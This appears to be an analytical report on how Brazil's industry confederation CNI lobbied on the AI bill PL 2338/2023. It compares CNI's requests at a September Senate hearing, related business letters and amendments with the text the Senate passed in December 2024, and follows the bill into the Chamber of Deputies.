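Danielly, a citizen from Rondônia, asked how the bill would make self-regulation effective. Aires replied that regulators would be much closer to the uses of AI and could perhaps fight abuses better than an inflexible law. That is possible, but closeness can also make regulators depend on the companies for information. Aires did not say who would approve the rules, check compliance or punish companies that broke them.

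Senator Gomes had addressed part of this problem on 4 July, when he rejected amendments to the rules on impact assessments. He argued that risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny and minimum guarantees, with protection for trade secrets. Prado objected to publishing even the conclusions of these assessments, because malicious actors could exploit the weaknesses disclosed. That is a reason to withhold technical details, but if companies wrote the rules and also kept all the conclusions secret, outsiders would have little way of knowing whether self-regulation worked.

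Aires's last request was that the most specialised agency take precedence over the central authority in the SIA, the bill's system of regulators. She said the United States follows this principle. Under her proposal, the body with the most relevant expertise would oversee any sector without a regulator. She doubted that one authority could have enough staff and money to regulate everyone, and warned that overlapping rules would distort competition.

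IAB found an overlap with existing health rules. The July text classified diagnostic software as high-risk if it posed a relevant risk to patients, but the health regulator Anvisa already sorts medical devices into four levels with different registration rules. IAB thought the two systems would conflict. For a company that makes medical software, such a conflict is a good reason to let Anvisa decide.

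The argument is less convincing for most of CNI's members. Aires did not name the body that would regulate a steelworks or a clothing factory. She also worried that similar products would face different rules, but giving specialised agencies more power could make that worse. The same inspection camera might come under one set of rules in a medical device factory and another in a car parts factory, and a central authority is the obvious way to prevent that. Senator Gomes defended his text as a balance between central and specialised regulation, with a general law that delegates sector-specific rules to each sector's own authority.

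### Jobs and retraining

Gabriel, a citizen from Acre, asked how Congress would support training in AI, and João, a citizen from the Federal District, asked for guarantees that AI would be a tool and not a substitute for workers. Aires answered them together. The Constitution protects workers against automation, and she thought the best protection was vocational training, which would let them move to other jobs and use the new tools. She repeated a remark she had heard, that AI will not replace workers but people who know how to use AI will. She thought the bill should address this.

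CNI has experience with training through SENAI, which also gives it an interest in more training. Aires's answer was reasonable, but she offered João no guarantee. Retraining also does little for someone whom an automated system has unfairly rejected or dismissed. She did not mention a measure already in the rapporteur's text, from an amendment by Fabiano Contarato. It called for working with the Ministry of Labour to assess AI's effects on the workforce, in order to limit the harm to workers.

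### A panel that agreed with itself

Aires opened by saying that CNI agreed with everything the earlier speakers had said. Later she could not remember who had made a particular point, because she had been agreeing with everyone.

The speakers disagreed with one another. Ronaldo Lemos, director of the Rio institute ITS, criticised the bill for copying the European model, while Lang and Prado wanted it to copy more of the European exceptions. Lang also suggested deleting articles 5 and 6, on the rights of affected people. He said that if the criteria for adding high-risk uses stayed, a public consultation of about six months could refine them. Aires wanted no additions to the list of high-risk uses. Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership asked for stronger incentives to use regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision.

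Lemos had the broadest proposal. He compared the bill to a football team of only defenders, because it dealt almost entirely with risk. He wanted the bill to also cover work and competition, including measures against the concentration of economic power and support for Brazilian industry. He also criticised the process, saying the Senate had published the contributions to its consultation only after someone filed a freedom of information request.

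The five agreed that the bill needed substantial changes, mostly to make it less burdensome for companies. Pontes, who had requested the hearing, opened it by defending his own Amendment No. 1. The panel included no trade union, consumer group, digital rights organisation or regulator, although Idec and Coalizão Direitos na Rede had both sent the committee written criticisms in May. Aires's agreement with the others is therefore weak evidence of how much support CNI had outside the hearing. Apart from a few questions from citizens, which she had two minutes to answer, she did not have to respond to objections to her proposals. The hearing ended after 85 minutes, and the bill went back to Senator Gomes the same day.

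## Written submissions, amendments and the text the Senate passed

Christina Aires told the senators in September that CNI had raised its concern about scientific and technological development in all its *manifestações*, a word that covers letters as well as speeches, and had put it to senators directly, according to the Senado Federal transcript. She said CNI had also already raised support for innovation and the overlap between regulators. She did not name any documents or give dates.

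No copy of the white paper that Jefferson Gomes attributed to CNI and 650 business leaders has been found either, so its signatories and requests remain unknown. Gomes mentioned it on 1 July, so it predates the changes the rapporteur read out three days later.

The press office of the industry ministry, MDIC, told the Brazilian news outlet Nucleo that CNI had presented suggestions both to the ministry and directly to the Senate. The office said these proposals "were not fully accepted" but did not list them.

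CNI also publishes a Legislative Agenda each year with its positions on bills before Congress. The 2024 edition is unlikely to help, because Congress held its session on it on 19 March (transcript, Congresso Nacional, 2024), five weeks before the rapporteur presented his first text. It therefore could not have addressed the wording that CNI later disputed. CNI's *Agenda Legislativa 2026* (2026) is a programme for the whole of Congress, covering tax, labour law, infrastructure and much else, rather than a submission to the AI committee.

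### Letters that CNI did not sign

Other business groups left a clearer written record than CNI did. Three of their letters about the bill are public, and CNI's name does not appear on any of them.

Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), dated 3 May, has 24 signatories, including the electrical and electronics industry association Abinee and the software association Abes. They responded to the April text and asked the committee to:

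- make the SIA a body of equals and delete the articles giving one authority power over the rest
- leave civil liability to existing law
- reconsider the new rights, which would apply to every system with a layer of AI and could set off mass litigation
- avoid new penalties for conduct that other laws already punish
- reduce the governance work, including the preliminary assessment

Much of this resembles what Aires said four months later, but the two differ on how established AI is in Brazil. The forum said it was at an early stage, with most sectors running their first proofs of concept, and so argued for more time. Aires described it as ordinary software that factories already depend on, and argued that the bill would therefore burden existing production.

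An undated open letter to Congress, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, has 36 signatories, at least 11 of which also signed the May letter. It is more sceptical of a general AI law. The signatories wanted Congress to build on existing statutes and regulators, and to study the economic impact before voting on any broad, prescriptive bill. Aires, by contrast, accepted risk-based regulation but tried to narrow it.

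The last letter, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), is dated 3 December and deals only with copyright. The signatories asked senators to remove the copyright rules or, failing that, to make AI training lawful unless rights holders opt out. They are mostly technology and farming associations, along with the American chamber of commerce and Movimento Brasil Competitivo, the group Ana Bialer represented in July. They call themselves the productive sector, which could be taken to include CNI. Aires had not raised copyright.

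Some of CNI's members may well belong to associations that signed the letters, but the letters cannot be taken as CNI's position. The confederation could have had reasons for not signing, such as disagreement among its sectors.

### Amendments that resemble CNI's requests

No known amendment credits CNI in its written justification. This is weak evidence that CNI had no influence on the amendments, because senators do not have to say where an idea came from.

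The press has not attributed any numbered amendment to CNI. The closest claim appeared in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, where the communications researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins wrote that CNI wanted to remove the bill's protections for workers. They said the 28 November version dropped most of the rules in article 58, including measures against mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions affecting workers. They cited no CNI document. Aires had not asked the committee to delete anything on worker protections.

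Nucleo reported that the rapporteur rejected proposals from CNI, MDIC and the private sector. MDIC's own wording is weaker and allows for the possibility that the proposals partly succeeded. Without the proposals themselves, it is impossible to say which description is more accurate.

A few amendments match CNI's requests but have no known connection to it. Jesus's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* would have made the preliminary assessment in article 12 voluntary, saying that companies "may" carry it out. That goes further than Aires, who still wanted an assessment whenever the lists left doubt about a system's level of risk. Senado Federal's *Emenda ao Substitutivo ao PL 2338, de 2023* would have made the high-risk list in article 14 depend on the probability and severity of harm. A company could then have argued that its system was not dangerous enough to count as high-risk, even if it was used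 for a listed purpose.

Shared wording would be better evidence than shared aims. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* reports that two senators visited Washington in March 2024 with a delegation that met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that they afterwards filed dozens of amendments, some of them in identical language. If CNI's white paper ever appears, anyone could compare its wording with that of the amendments.

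### Amendment No. 231

The amendment closest to CNI's complaint about factory software came on 9 December, the day before the final vote. Amin (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed three additions to the list of systems outside the law:

- systems used in internal or intermediate business, commercial or industrial processes
- systems that do not relate to or interact with people
- systems that create no risk

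Esperidião Amin, a senator from Santa Catarina, argued that companies use many AI systems simply to monitor equipment, materials and operating conditions. He cited electronic fuel injection as a system unrelated to people, and spellcheckers, character recognition and translation as systems without risk. He thought general law and sector rules were enough for all of these, and that the bill should focus on complex systems with significant risks.

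Aires had made almost the same point about machines that communicate with other machines. But Amin did not mention CNI in his justification, and no other evidence connects the confederation to the amendment.

The amendment was also much broader than Aires had requested. Amin treated his additions as separate cases, so a system would apparently have needed to meet only one of them to be exempt. Software that ranks job applicants or monitors staff could have been exempt because it is part of a company's internal processes, even though article 14 listed such uses as high-risk. She had not asked for any use to be removed from that list. The amendment also exempted systems without risk, but Amin did not say who would assess a system to establish that it had none.

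According to the Senado Federal log, Amin filed 30 of the 45 amendments presented on the Senate floor and later withdrew 14 of them. He kept No. 231, but Eduardo Gomes recommended rejecting it along with every other remaining floor amendment. Parties could still request a separate vote on an amendment, and Amin's party did so for his No. 239 but not for No. 231. The parties then withdrew all these requests, and No. 231 failed without a separate vote.

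### The votes of November and December

The committee had done little in public since Aires's hearing. Senators filed only four amendments between then and 28 November, when Gomes read out a new version of his text. They filed 47 on 2 December alone, the day before the committee was due to vote.

The committee put off that vote as well. Congresso em Foco, a political news site, reported that government and opposition senators had objected to two points in the text, and that Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond. Carlos Viana said the committee would vote on 5 December with or without agreement.

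The argument that week was mainly about online content. Gomes removed several passages on information integrity to get the text through on 5 December, but kept it as a general principle, according to Brasil de Fato. The committee approved the text by symbolic vote, in which senators do not record individual votes. Viana thanked Rodrigo Pacheco for working personally towards a consensus, according to Senado Federal (2024).

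Another clue to the deal is that, according to the log, Gomes added just one amendment between 3 and 5 December to those he accepted in full, No. 157 by Marcos Rogério. This is probably the amendment that Nucleo linked to the removal of content recommendation systems from the high-risk list. In *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, Rogério wanted a separate law, rather than this bill, to regulate online content that affects free expression, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend it. The amendment has no obvious connection with anything Aires requested.

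By then Gomes had accepted 84 committee amendments in full or in part. BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* gives the figure as 49, which matches an earlier list from 28 November. The many late amendments therefore had some effect, although partial acceptance can mean adopting only a few words.

On 10 December the full Senate approved the bill, also by symbolic vote. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* lists Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão as opposed. The official log also lists Magno Malta.

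### Did CNI stall the vote?

Valente and Martins wrote in Brasil de Fato that the committee had failed to vote on the report because of lobbying by technology companies and CNI, together with resistance from the right and far right. They cited no document, meeting or named source. Both belong to Diracom, a group that campaigns for the right to communication, and they wanted a stronger bill. They also suggested that business had "possibly" influenced the economic ministries that had begun pushing for a weaker text.

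A more restrained news report in Brasil de Fato a few days later names CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill, but attributes the July postponement to a decision by Viana. Congresso em Foco attributes the delays to disagreement between business, large technology companies and the rapporteur, and does not mention CNI.

Aires said CNI looked very favourably on the committee's decision to pause and listen to the sectors and society, but she did not say that CNI had requested the pause. She told the committee that CNI was using the time for a detailed technical round with all its sectors, and that universities and some public bodies had also asked to take part. MDIC confirmed meeting CNI's representatives and told Nucleo that there was "no change" regarding what they had discussed, which may mean only that the ministry kept its position.

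It is reasonable to conclude that CNI lobbied for changes and benefited from the extra months, but there is no evidence that it caused the delay. Several senators had their own reasons to wait, and on 9 July Rogério filed formal requests to postpone both the debate and the vote. CNI is unlikely to have caused the two-day delay in December, because the known dispute was over online content.

### What CNI asked for and what the Senate passed

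The table compares Aires's seven main requests with the text that was before the committee when she spoke and the text the Senate passed.

| Request in September | Earlier text | Text passed on 10 December | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties before a system reaches the market | Research, testing and development exempt only for exclusively scientific purposes | Research, testing and development exempt until the system goes on the market or into service | Met |
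| Lighter rules for innovation, based on the Innovation Law | Simplified rules for open standards and an undefined "national promotion" | Simplified rules also for industrial innovation and public-interest projects, in wording added on 28 November | Partly met |
| A law that covers only high-risk systems | General principles and some rights apply to every system | Low-risk systems remain under general rules | Refused |
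| A closed list of high-risk uses | Regulators can add uses | Regulators can still add uses | Refused |
| A preliminary assessment only in cases of doubt | Required for every system, unless a regulator simplifies or waives it | Voluntary as a general rule | Met |
| Clearer provision for regulated self-regulation | Companies can adopt codes, international standards and certification | Self-regulation bodies also take part in the SIA | Partly met |
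| Priority for the most specialised regulator | Sector regulators keep their fields, and a central authority covers the rest | The data protection authority, ANPD, supervises a system that includes the sector regulators | Partly met |

The exemption for development is the clearest gain. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) quotes the new wording, which covers investigation, research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, whether or not the purpose is scientific. A company could now build an inspection system to sell without the law applying during development. It is still unclear whether the exemption covers a trial on a working production line.

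The preliminary assessment matters more for everyday costs. The Senate's text makes it optional, so a plant with forty low-risk systems could keep no records of their risk. The Senate went further than Aires, because a company can skip the assessment even when it is unsure of the risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to make the assessment compulsory again, and argues that this could not affect innovation because development is already exempt. That argument addresses Aires's objection to having a regulator beside the programmer, but not the objection about paperwork, which arises once a factory starts using the system.

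CNI lost on the scope of the law. The Chamber of Deputies' summary of the passed text, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, still defines AI broadly enough to include most software that makes predictions or recommendations from data. Brasil de Fato reported that low-risk tools remain subject to general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. These rules would require little of a system such as an inspection camera, so the defeat may have hurt CNI's members less than it first appears.

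The bill kept the power to extend the high-risk list despite an attempt to remove it. Valente and Martins wrote that negotiators had been moving towards a closed list in late November, but that the text read on 28 November kept the power. Aires had also wanted a list of uses that are not high-risk. When she spoke, Article 14 already contained exceptions for systems that do not decide an outcome, so those exceptions were not a response to her.

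The same caution applies to two of the requests marked as partly met, those on self-regulation and sector regulators. The earlier text already contained much of what Aires wanted on both, and the final system is still centred on a single authority.

The closest match in wording concerns innovation. The version of 28 November allowed simplified rules for innovation and research "in the productive environment", aimed at technological autonomy and the development of national industry. It also mentioned projects that help solve Brazilian problems, a phrase very close to one Aires had used. But this wording comes almost directly from the opening article of the Innovation Law and from article 218 of the Constitution, both of which she had cited, so anyone working from those texts, including a ministry lawyer, could have written the same clause.

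Other matches between CNI's requests and the final text are no easier to trace to CNI. Luis Fernando Prado had asked for the same development exemption at the same hearing and pointed to the European wording. Jesus had proposed a voluntary assessment. CNI may have helped persuade Gomes on either point, but the matches alone do not show that it did.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. By late May, members of the Chamber's special committee had filed four requests for hearings with CNI among the proposed guests, according to a list published by Capital Digital (2025). The subjects included competitiveness and the difficulty of complying with the bill. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) found that the private sector supplied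 33.1% of the outside speakers up to 30 September, more than any other group, but this does not show what CNI asked the deputies to change. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais and a member of CNI, said in its study of the Senate's text that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty for companies. That premise is more favourable to legislation than Aires's warning about deindustrialisation, though FIEMG does not speak for CNI. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) on 26 May 2026 predicted that the bill would return to the Chamber's agenda with a companion bill from the federal executive to create the SIA. In June 2026 the Chamber postponed the vote, with the rapporteur's report still unfinished.
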